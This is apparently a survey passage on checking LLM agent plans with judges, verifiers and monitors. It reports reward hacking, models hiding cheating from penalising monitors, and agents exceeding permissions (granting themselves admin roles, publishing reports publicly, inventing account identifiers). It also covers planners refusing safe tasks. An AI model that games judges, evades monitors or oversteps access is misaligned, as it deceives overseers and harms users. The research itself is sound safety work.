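With ten attempts instead of one, the agent is four times as likely to complete the task and four times as likely to execute an unsafe plan.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make the argument about resampling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write many programs for each task in two coding benchmarks, used the benchmarks' standard tests as the verifier, and then ran much more thorough tests on the programs that passed. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the standard tests. For some, this share was so large that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

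In practice, the unsafe share of accepted plans tends to rise with each attempt, because tasks differ in difficulty. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) point out in *More Bang for the Buck* that a problem is more likely to be hard if several attempts at it have already failed. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 90% of proposals safe, and half are hard, with 20% safe. With the same judge as before, 4% of the plans accepted at the first attempt are unsafe, compared with 11% at the second and 17% at the fourth. By the fourth attempt, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard.

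The number of attempts to allow therefore depends on how much harm an unsafe plan does. In the example above, if an unsafe plan does ten times as much harm as a safe one does good, the first attempt is worth making but the second is not. Stroebl and colleagues did this calculation with their measured results. Even when attempts cost nothing to run, the best number was often below ten, and it could be zero when the model was weak and errors did a lot of harm.

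### Asking more judges

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so adding judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. If three independent judges with the error rates above all had to accept a plan, only one in 8,000 unsafe plans would pass, and 86% of safe plans still would.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth depends on the average correlation *r* between their errors:

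```
effective votes  =  k / ( 1 + (k − 1) r )
```

The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. By this formula, no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than 1/*r*, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges with the same individual accuracy. People also disagreed about many of the items, so the figures may be better on clearer questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for judges that compare pairs of answers. Its ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, even when they were unanimous.

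A majority vote can even make things worse. In the formula for the unsafe share, only the ratio *f*/*t* depends on the judge. If a vote multiplies *f* by more than it multiplies *t*, the unsafe share goes up. Iyengar proves this condition and tests it with eight LLM judges, comparing a single call to a random judge with the majority of nine such calls:

| Benchmark | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Effect on precision |
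|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 1.05 times as many | 1.03 times as many | Lower on 61% of tasks, about the same on average |
| GPQA (science) | 0.75 times as many | 1.07 times as many | Higher on 86% of tasks |

Voting affects precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, by amplifying whatever most of the judges get right or wrong. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting made those answers more likely to pass. Wrong answers to the science questions were more often accepted by only a minority of judges, and voting filtered those out.

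### The same judge with a stronger planner

The false-acceptance rate *f* also depends on the planner. Iyengar looked at programs that 17 models wrote for HumanEval, one of the two coding benchmarks that Stroebl and colleagues used. The standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The rate almost always rose with capability.

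This is consistent with the finding that weaker models have more wrong programs among those that pass, because *f* is a share of wrong programs and the other rate is a share of passing programs. Suppose a weak model writes correct programs 10% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. With the two measured values of *f*, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3.3% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though each one is more likely to pass.

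Assuming that the *f* measured on the weak model also holds for the strong one gives an estimate that 0.17% of accepted programs are wrong, about one-twentieth of the actual share. Iyengar therefore recommends remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever the model that generates the answers changes, especially for decisions that affect safety. If the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, adjusting the threshold can help. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did.

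The measurements of resampling, voting and planner strength come from mathematics, science questions, language tasks and code, not from plan safety. The formulas still apply to plan safety because they only count acceptances and mistakes, but the rates may differ. Mathematics problems have correct answers to compare with, while people often disagree about whether a plan is safe.

### A judge that supplies the facts or the rules

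When a judge labels the facts and a program computes the verdict, the guarantee holds only if the labels are right. TRAC's theorem has the same condition. If a session needs 30 labels, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%.

A wrong verdict is less likely than a wrong label, because many wrong labels don't change the verdict. For example, the rule against exporting a customer's data after the customer withdraws consent allows exports before the withdrawal, so the labeller can miss one of those without changing the verdict. Other errors, such as a false report of a withdrawal, can only lead to false alarms.

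Designers can use this by choosing what the labeller reports when it is unsure. For this rule, it should report a withdrawal. For a rule that requires approval before a refund, it should report no approval. Both choices reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. The method fails if the same fact makes one rule stricter and another more lenient, because then neither answer is cautious for both rules.

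If a language model writes the specification or the environment model, the guarantee depends on the translation being correct. The best models translate more than 90% of short, clear sentences correctly, but a specification contains many sentences. Soteria's specification has 98 formulas, and if each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was wrong.

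A wrong formula does more damage than a wrong label because it affects every plan to which the rule applies. But the model writes the specification only once, before the agent acts, so people have time to review it, which they couldn't do for 30 labels in every session.

### Training the planner against the judge

The calculations so far treat *f* as fixed for a given planner. This assumption fails if the planner learns from the judge's verdicts. If approval is rewarded, the planner can increase its reward by producing better plans or by producing bad plans that the judge accepts, and training does not distinguish between the two.

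Zhou shows this with a 4-billion-parameter model that answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and learned to produce answers it would accept. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. In the formula, *t* stayed at about 96% while *f* rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the acceptance rate did not become inflated.

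The new mistakes also fooled other models. A panel of three judges from different model families, which had to be unanimous, accepted 44% of the wrong answers before this training and 55% after it, although only one of the judges had taken part in the training. When Zhou used the whole panel as the reward, the panel ended up accepting 73% of the wrong answers. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by preventing it from reasoning before it answered. When it was allowed to reason, most of its answers were right, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 points.

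Similar patterns appear in other areas:

- Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models on scores from small LLM judges and used a stronger judge as a reference. When the small judges scored without reasoning, their scores kept rising while the reference scores began to fall. When they reasoned first, both scores rose, but the trained models had learned to deceive the reference judge and other strong judges too.
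- *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that in counselling and creative writing, scores from the reward model climbed while quality on a separate benchmark started to decline.
- In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy improved at first and then collapsed late in training, even as the reward continued to increase. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

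Penalising bad behaviour has a similar problem. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, cites an experiment from 2025 by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training it still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intent. Hochberg's own mathematical model describes when this should happen. A violation that succeeds earns a reward of 1, and one that the monitor detects earns nothing. Hiding a violation then pays better than committing it openly if:

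```
chance of detecting an open violation − chance of detecting a hidden one  >  cost of hiding it
```

If the monitor catches 90% of open violations and 40% of hidden ones, hiding a violation is worthwhile unless the effort outweighs half the reward. When violations are hidden, the monitor raises fewer alarms, so the penalty appears to have worked. Hiding has no advantage if violations earn nothing even when the monitor misses them. A sound verifier ensures this for the rules it can check, because a forbidden plan never runs and so can't earn a reward for its results.

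A judge's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well it will work during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it when a monitor detected this. With an LLM judge as the monitor, most training runs still ended in cheating. They also simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A real judge makes the same mistakes repeatedly, which gives the model a pattern to learn that random mistakes lack.

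This can happen without changing the planner's weights. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that choosing among outputs and revising prompts can also exploit an evaluator's mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that automatically revised prompts and picked up vocabulary the judge scored highly, which raised the score without improving the work. A loop that feeds a judge's criticism back to the planner could have the same effect over many rounds.

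Some defences work well where there is a definite answer. When told to recompute the answer, Zhou's judge still accepted 72% of the wrong ones. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing cut that to 1.2%. The judge could solve 93% of the problems itself, but it tended to go along with an answer it had been shown. It is unclear how to apply this defence to plan safety, because a task can have many safe plans, and one that differs from the judge's own may still be safe. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to its criteria first, but did not test this.

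Another option for planning is to replace the judge during training. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses the plan validator VAL to provide reward instead of only as a filter, so an invalid plan can't earn the reward for a valid one. The planner can still learn to exploit anything the PDDL description leaves out, so the description has to be right.

### Hazards that no rule mentions

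The reason to use a learned judge is that the specification leaves out some hazards. The formal guarantee doesn't cover those hazards, so the judge can't weaken it there, and unless a person reviews the plan, only the judge can catch them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two incidents involving Auto Mode, the judge in Claude Code that Sistla and colleagues compared with Tether. In the first, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Auto Mode blocked the agent when it tried to give itself a role with full administrative control. A rule against that role would also have blocked the agent when a user wanted the role assigned. In the second, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.

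Auto Mode approves commands alone, so its error rates are the closest available data for the calculations above. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Auto Mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and let through 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the judge took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

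Anthropic also limits how much the agent can influence the verdict. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because an agent could use them to talk the judge into a bad decision. Removing the explanations improved the judge's results on actions that users had not wanted.

These error rates should be compared with those of people approving each command themselves, which is the alternative for many users. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

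A system can use a judge without letting it overrule a verifier. Auto Mode should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks. But the judge decides which actions fall into that category, so it can still let a prohibited one through. If someone can write the prohibition as a formula, a verifier can enforce it, and the judge can veto plans that pass the verifier. Suppose 5% of the plans that pass contain a hazard the verifier's rules don't mention. If the judge's error rates for single commands also held for whole plans, its veto would cut that share to about 0.9% without changing the verifier's guarantee.

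## What happens to the task when a verifier rejects a plan?

A rejection prevents a violation, but the user still needs the task done. The system can stop, ask a person, let the planner try again, substitute a permitted action, or switch to a safe routine. In published tests, some agents almost never finished a task without breaking a rule, while others finished more tasks with a verifier than without one.

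### Five responses

Suppose an airline agent proposes a refund of $140 and the limit is $100.

| Response | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The agent pays nothing and ends the session | The customer was entitled to $100 |
| Ask a person | A supervisor decides | The supervisor is slow, or approves out of habit |
| Retry with feedback | The agent learns the limit and makes a new proposal | It repeats itself or looks for a way around the rule |
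| Substitute a permitted action | The system pays $100 | The customer had not agreed to $100 |
| Fall back to a safe routine | The system puts the request in a queue for staff | The routine may not be safe at every point where it could start |

Many systems combine several responses to a rejected plan. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) describes a test with simulated sellers in which a seller gets one chance to revise a rejected offer and takes no action that round if the revision is also rejected. The feedback leaves out the buyer's price limit, which a more detailed explanation could reveal.

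Systems often hand the task to a person when the request is unclear. In *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026), an LLM completed all 24 engineering episodes with normal requirements but only 13 of 24 with ambiguous ones, and people took over the other 11. The ambiguous episodes also used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the normal ones.

Robots benefit when a rejected step is repaired before they move. The checker in *SAGE* (2026) blocked 206 actions whose preconditions did not hold, such as placing an object in a closed container, and repaired them before execution. This raised the share of successful steps by 10.7 percentage points for the simplest planner. For SAGE's own planner, which made fewer such mistakes, the gain was 1.6 points and not statistically significant.

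### Stranded by earlier actions

He and colleagues point out that a block can come too late, because the agent's earlier actions may have left it with no way to recover. Suppose a passenger wants to move from a morning flight to an evening one. The agent cancels the morning booking, which the rules allow, and then tries to pay for the evening flight with a voucher. The monitor blocks the payment because the rules exclude vouchers for that fare. If the passenger has no other means of payment and someone else has taken the morning seat, the passenger has no flight, even though the monitor applied the rules correctly to both actions.

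A shield checks future steps only for rule violations, and ending up without a flight breaks no rule. To prevent this, the designer has to add a rule, such as requiring the agent to secure the new booking before cancelling the old one. Checking the whole plan against that rule would expose the problem before the agent cancels anything.

After a verifier rejects a plan, the agent can sometimes return to an earlier state. It can restore a file to an earlier version, for example, but it can't unsend an email. *AgentRewind* (2026) compares several responses to a rejection, including continuing from the current state and restarting with a record of every earlier attempt.

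### Four outcomes

Counting violations alone rewards an agent that does nothing, and counting completed tasks alone rewards one that ignores the rules. The safe success rate counts only tasks that the agent completes without a violation. He and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4-mini on the 43 Toolathlon tasks show why this matters:

| Outcome | No guard | AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success: task completed, no rule broken | 1 | 0 |
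| Unsafe success: task completed, rule broken | 4 | 1 |
| Safe failure: task not completed, no rule broken | 17 | 40 |
| Unsafe failure: task not completed, rule broken | 21 | 2 |

AgentSpec, the rule-based monitor, raised the share of runs without a violation from 42% to 93%. But the agent failed the task in all of those runs, so the number of safe successes fell from one to zero.

A weakness of this measure is that the rate depends heavily on what the auditor counts as a violation. A single violation disqualifies a task, whether the agent skipped a precaution or cancelled the wrong flight.

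### The verifier-tax experiment

The best-known negative result comes from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*. They tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 shop tasks from τ-bench. Each model worked in three architectures:

- Tool-Calling: the model proposes a call and the system executes it.
- Triad: the model plans, then acts, then checks its own proposed action using general instructions.
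- Triad-Safety: the same, but the checking prompt also contains the rules of the airline or shop.

With three runs of each combination, this gave 2,970 episodes. The table shows the share of tasks completed, followed by the safe success rate.

| Model and tasks | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0% | 25.3 / 0.7% | 23.3 / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 / 0.0% | 20.0 / 0.0% | 21.5 / 0.6% |
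| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7% | 26.0 / 5.3% | 25.3 / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 / 2.6% | 5.5 / 4.4% | 5.5 / 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but safe success was below 5% in 11 of the 12 settings. Agents recovered from a block in at most 21% of cases for GPT-OSS-20B and almost never in the shop. The two architectures with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as Tool-Calling, which is the "tax" in the paper's title.

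Dantas and colleagues call this the most significant empirical finding in the literature on enforcement. They say it challenges the assumption that intercepting unsafe actions is enough for safe task completion. That is fair, but the experiment doesn't support the stronger conclusion that strict verification ruins the task.

In the system Sah and colleagues tested, the verifier was a learned judge. The same language model planned, acted and checked, with a different prompt for each role. After three rejections in one turn, the system executed the last proposal anyway, which removes any guarantee that a rejected plan won't run. This rule hardly affected the scores. It applied in only 28 episodes, and when the researchers recalculated the results with all of those counted as failures, just one episode changed from success to failure.

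Second, safe success was just as low without a verifier. In all eight comparisons with Tool-Calling, adding a verifier left the safe success rate unchanged or raised it slightly, and the share of completed tasks changed by less than four percentage points.

These agents usually failed even when nothing blocked them, so the recovery figures look different next to the overall success rates. Sah and colleagues define recovery as the share of episodes with a rejection that still end in success, whether safe or unsafe. For GPT-OSS-20B on the airline tasks with Triad-Safety, recovery was 21%, compared with a 23% success rate across all episodes. The near-zero figure for the shop covers only what they label safety rejections, and GPT-OSS-20B had three of these. After the much more common policy rejections, the model completed about 17% of shop tasks. Across both models, 21.3% of episodes with no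 rejection or tool error succeeded, compared with 18.7% of those with only a rejection and 7.7% of those with both.

Allowing more turns didn't help much either. In a separate test of GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, success rose from 3.2% with 15 turns to 5.2% with 30, and then stopped rising. In the main experiment, success was about 21% with 15 turns. Sah and colleagues say the two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the simulated customer behaves randomly, but such a large gap is a reason to be cautious about all the percentages.

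### What the 94% means

Sah and colleagues sometimes describe the 94% as a share of forbidden actions and sometimes as a share of episodes. The difference matters because at 94% per action, there is a 46% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts gets through. The count also overstates the system's success, because three rejections of the same proposal add three interceptions even if the system then executes that proposal.

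Neither version fits easily with the audit, which found that about a fifth of GPT-OSS-20B's shop episodes were unsafe successes even with a verifier. The verifier's instructions probably explain much of this. Most of the model's violations in the shop involved invented identifiers. In one episode without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to give any details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, got access to an account, and completed the task. The prompt in Triad-Safety requires the verifier to approve tools that search for a user, so a verifier that followed it would have approved the same lookup.

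Sah and colleagues propose a deterministic check that every identifier in a call appeared in an earlier tool result. Soteria's rules about where data comes from do something similar.

### Replacing the forbidden call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, took a different approach on the same benchmark. In their system, Agent-C, people write the policy as rules about the order and arguments of calls, and Agent-C translates these into logic. When the LLM generates a call, the solver Z3 checks whether these three things can be true together:

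```
the calls so far   and   the proposed call   and   the specification
```

If no later call could repair the violation, Agent-C discards the proposed call and has the model generate another. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to the start of the call and lower the probability of generating the same one again. Companies such as OpenAI don't give users that much control over generation, so for their models Agent-C sends the whole prompt again. If the retries run out, it records an error message instead of running the forbidden call.

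In one example, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, although its instructions prohibited it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

The table compares agents with and without Agent-C on ordinary tasks. Kamath and colleagues count a task toward "utility" only if the agent both completes it and complies, so utility is the rate of safe success.

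| Model and tasks | No violation | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 → 100% | 71.0 → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100% | 38.0 → 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 → 100% | 76.5 → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100% | 42.0 → 43.5% |

The 100% compliance rate follows from the design, as it does for Soteria. The gains in safe success are modest, and the last is only slightly larger than the reported margin of error, but enforcing the rules did not reduce safe success for either model. The abstract gives lower starting compliance rates, 83.7% for GPT-5 and 77.4% for Claude, which match an average that includes 34 tasks with malicious customers.

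Weaker planners gained much more. On the shop tasks, Qwen3-32B's safe success rate was 25.5% without a guard, 53.3% with Agent-C, 37.4% with AgentSpec, and 9.6% with DynaGuard, an LLM judge. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C, at 38.7% against 35.8%.

Kamath and colleagues also compared the two ways of replacing a call, using the smaller Qwen3-8B. In the shop, going back within the call gave 42.1% safe success and sending the whole prompt again gave 36.5%, compared with 11.3% without a guard. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on control over the model's generation.

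### Explaining the rejection

In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling the planner why its plan failed helps. Their system, VIRF, checks complete plans for a simulated kitchen robot. It applies each action to a symbolic description of the scene, and a reasoning program then searches for dangerous combinations of facts.

Suppose the robot has to heat soup and plans to put the pot in the microwave, close the door and switch the microwave on. The first two steps pass. The verifier classifies the third as unsafe because the microwave would be on with a pot inside, and one of its general rules is that pots are metal. VIRF sends the planner a report with the failed step, the rule, the facts that triggered it and a suggested correction. The planner then revises the plan so that the robot first pours the soup into a glass bowl.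 If VIRF lacks a fact it needs, it asks the user.

In one version of the experiment, the report was replaced by a bare message that the plan was invalid, with the same planner (Gemini 2.5), verifier and 210 tasks:

| Set-up | Plans with a hazardous action | Goals reached | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| Verifier, bare rejection | 0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
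| Verifier, explanation | 0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

When the verifier rejected a plan without an explanation, the planner often gave up on tasks it could have done safely. Adding an explanation raised the share of goals reached by 13.9 percentage points without letting any hazards through. The explanation included both a reason and a suggested correction, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

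Explanations may help partly because the planner learns the rules from them, which it doesn't see beforehand in VIRF. When Wu and colleagues put all the rules in the prompt and used no verifier, the planner reached 70.5% of goals, more than with bare rejections, although 0.9% of plans were still hazardous. An airline agent already has the policy in its prompt, so an explanation may help it less.

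The zeros also depend on accurate scene descriptions. A person checked each one by hand for this test, whereas VIRF's own image-recognition system was only 76.3% accurate.

The same verifier gave very different results with weaker planners:

| Planner | Goals reached, no verifier | Goals reached, VIRF | Safe tasks refused, VIRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 7.0% | 0% | 97.9% |
| Qwen-72B | 36.0% | 47.6% | 30.1% |
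| Gemini 2.5 | 56.8% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

The smallest model couldn't use the explanations and refused almost everything.

### When blocking completes the task

In some tasks, the correct outcome is that nothing changes. If a customer asks for a cancellation that the policy forbids, an agent that cancels fails the task, and a checker that blocks the call may be enough for the agent to succeed.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found this effect on the airline tasks from *τ²-Bench*. They added four short deterministic checks that read the database before a change and return a reason if they reject the change. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that experiment. Success here means the database ended in the right state, so it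 isn't quite a safe success rate.

In one task, the customer lies about when they booked. Agents with the checks solved it in all 16 attempts, while each set-up without them solved it at most once in 16. In another task, GPT-4o-mini kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

The checks gave no benefit on a sample of shop tasks, where the success rate went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The shop's tools already reject many forbidden calls and return an error, so the checks had little left to block. Badly written checks can also block correct actions. Reddy and colleagues audited their baggage rule and found that 40 of its 42 rejections had done so.

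### What separates good outcomes from bad ones?

The kind of verifier determines whether forbidden actions get through, but whether the agent then finishes the task depends more on the planner and the feedback it receives with the rejection. VIRF provides the clearest evidence for both factors because Wu and colleagues varied them separately. Feedback alone isn't enough, since the agents in Sah and colleagues' experiment also received reasons for rejections and still usually failed.

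Safe success was near zero in that experiment but 42% for Qwen3-8B with Agent-C on the same shop tasks, and this difference is harder to explain. The planner's size can't fully explain it, since Qwen3-8B is smaller than GPT-OSS-20B. The verifier can't either, because without one Qwen3-8B still had a safe success rate of 11.3%, while GPT-OSS-20B had 0% despite completing 21% of the tasks. Sah and colleagues' audit counted invented identifiers as violations, whereas Kamath and colleagues measured compliance with the policies they had encoded. The simulated customers also differed: one study used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the other used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

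Kamath and colleagues' comparison keeps the planner and tasks fixed but changes both the verifier and what happens after a rejection. Agent-C generates a new call before it reports an error, while the judge and AgentSpec reject the call and report the error immediately. The judge's low score could therefore come from its mistakes, the lack of a replacement call, or both. To separate these causes, the judge would need the same retries as Agent-C. Measuring how much of the verifier tax comes from using a learned judge would require repeating Sah and colleagues' experiment with a solver instead of the judge, keeping the same models, simulated customer and audit.

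## What can be guaranteed when the world is only partly modelled?

A proof about a plan applies only to the modelled environment, and no model of a live system is complete. Soteria's contracts describe what the cancellation tool returns for valid inputs, but they don't cover a clerk editing the same booking a second later. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for an agent's whole task.

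Researchers have responded in two main ways. Some estimate from past runs how often a system stays safe, and offer that probability as the guarantee. Others, in a programme called guaranteed safe AI, want to model more of the world explicitly and prove properties of the model. In 2026 AI made proofs about software much easier to produce, which helps the programme deal with code but hardly helps it deal with human behaviour.

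### Three checks in a care home

A caregiver tells a service robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed, and avoid disturbing anyone during rest periods. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to propose three layers of checks, each run as soon as the information it needs is available.

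| Layer | Question | Earliest time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Does the plan match the request and the rules? | Before the robot observes anything | Reject a route through a bathroom with the camera on |
| Operational | Do current conditions fall within those the robot has certification for? | Once the sensors have reported | Skip Room 15, where staff are carrying out a procedure |
| Functional | Is each movement physically safe? | While the robot moves | Stop when a resident steps into the corridor |

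Each layer has a contract with an assumption, a guarantee, and a probability that the guarantee holds. One layer's guarantee is the next one's assumption. For example, the operational layer assumes that the plan includes only rooms the caregiver may send the robot to.

Limits accumulate from the upper layers to the lower ones. If the user layer caps the robot's speed at 1 metre per second and the operational layer caps it at 0.5 in a dim corridor, the lower cap applies. Lower layers report problems back up, so if furniture blocks the way in Room 18, the planner can revise the plan.

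The argument for three layers is that safety depends on information that becomes available at different times. Two runs can have the same plan and differ only in whether Room 15 is free. A check that uses only the plan must give both runs the same result, so it is wrong about one of them. A check that also uses the conditions has the same problem, because somebody may step into the corridor in one run and not in the other. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that no single guardrail can certify all three kinds of safety.

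This claim holds for facts that don't exist yet, but a plan can contain its own checks. It might include a rule that the robot skips any room where a procedure is under way. A verifier can prove in advance that every path through the plan follows this rule, as Soteria proves that a plan branches on the flown-flights check. Only the sensor reading has to wait until the plan runs. A single program could also run all three checks at different times, though Bensalem and colleagues would count this as the same three stages inside one component. They argue for a position and report no experiment.

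### Combining three probabilities

Suppose the user layer's guarantee holds in 99% of runs. The operational layer's holds in 99% of those, and the functional layer's holds in 99% of the runs where both of the others held. Then:

```
P(safe)  =  P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given both)
         =  0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99  =  0.970
```

This is exact, and it doesn't assume that the layers fail independently. Often, though, testers know only how often each layer fails overall. In the worst case the failures never coincide, so three failure rates of 1% add up to 3%:

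```
P(safe)  ≥  0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2  =  0.97
```

In the best case, all three layers fail in the same runs, and 99% of runs are safe. Shared failures help here because a run is unsafe if any layer fails. They make a panel of judges that must all approve a plan less safe, because the panel stops an unsafe plan if just one judge rejects it.

Bensalem and colleagues also give a tighter lower bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, but it isn't valid as written. If all three layers fail together in 1% of runs and never fail otherwise, each of the three pairs adds 0.01. The formula then gives 1 − 0.03 + 0.03 = 1.00, although only 99% of runs are safe. Adding only two of the three pairs gives a valid bound, which here is exactly 0.99. The mistake could matter in practice because, if one language model runs several layers, a single bad prompt can make them all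 fail at once.

A 97% chance of safety on each run is a weak guarantee for a robot that works all day, because the chance of at least one unsafe run in 50 independent runs is about 78%.

Figures like these also require a lot of testing. If a layer's guarantee holds in all of 299 independent runs, testers can say with 95% confidence that it holds at least 99% of the time. An error in one layer's figure also makes the total wrong. If the operational layer's figure is actually 0.95, not 0.99, the total drops from 0.970 to 0.931.

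A simpler method is to test the complete robot. If no layer fails in 299 runs, those runs show that the whole system is safe at least 99% of the time, a stronger guarantee than the 97% from combining the layers. Separate figures for each layer still help engineers find the weak one. But if they replace the user layer, different plans reach the operational layer, so they have to measure its conditional figure again too.

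### Learning the risk from past runs

ProbGuard is a monitor that estimates how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state. It uses a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. ProbGuard reduces recorded runs to sequences of coarse states and estimates these probabilities from how often each state followed another. While the agent works, the monitor computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the current one and intervenes if it exceeds a limit the user has set.

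Suppose a household robot is heating a pan. In state A the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen. In 80% of the recorded cases it then finished and switched the stove off, and in 20% it went to another room, which is state B. From B, it came back half the time, and the other half the pan caught fire. The risks are:

```
risk(A)  =  0.2 × risk(B)
risk(B)  =  0.5 × risk(A) + 0.5
```

Solving these gives 11% for A and 56% for B. With a limit of 30%, the monitor doesn't intervene while the robot is in the kitchen, but does as soon as the robot walks out. With a limit of 10%, the monitor intervenes when the robot switches the stove on.

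ProbGuard resembles a probabilistic shield but uses a different kind of model. A shield's model gives the outcomes of every action the agent could choose, whereas ProbGuard's Markov chain describes only what one agent tends to do in one environment. The chain therefore needs no description of the environment's rules, but it becomes inaccurate if the agent's behaviour changes.

ProbGuard's statistical guarantee is that, with enough runs, the learned probabilities are probably close to the true ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 independent visits to a state are enough to estimate one of its probabilities to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Common states reach that number quickly, but the states just before an accident may have only a handful of visits.

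In tests with a simulated household robot, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 65.37%, and the robot still completed up to 80.4% of its tasks. Even at the best setting, about a third of the unsafe behaviour remained. In simulated driving, ProbGuard gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds in advance. Dantas and colleagues cite the 65.37% figure when they call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety, but they add that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

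### Asking a person when the answer is unclear

A planner can also measure its own uncertainty and ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. In one example, a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

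The method works like this, with a target of 90%:

1. Collect 99 sample tasks and have people mark the right action in each.
2. Record the probability that the LLM gave to the right action in each task.
3. Take the tenth-lowest of these 99 probabilities as the threshold.
4. In a new task, keep every action whose probability reaches the threshold. If exactly one is left, do it. Otherwise, ask a person.

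If the new task comes from the same source as the samples, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100. The method drops the right action only if the new task ranks among the lowest ten, which happens at most 10% of the time. This argument doesn't depend on how the LLM works. For a plan with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each task by its least confident step, so that the guarantee covers the whole plan.

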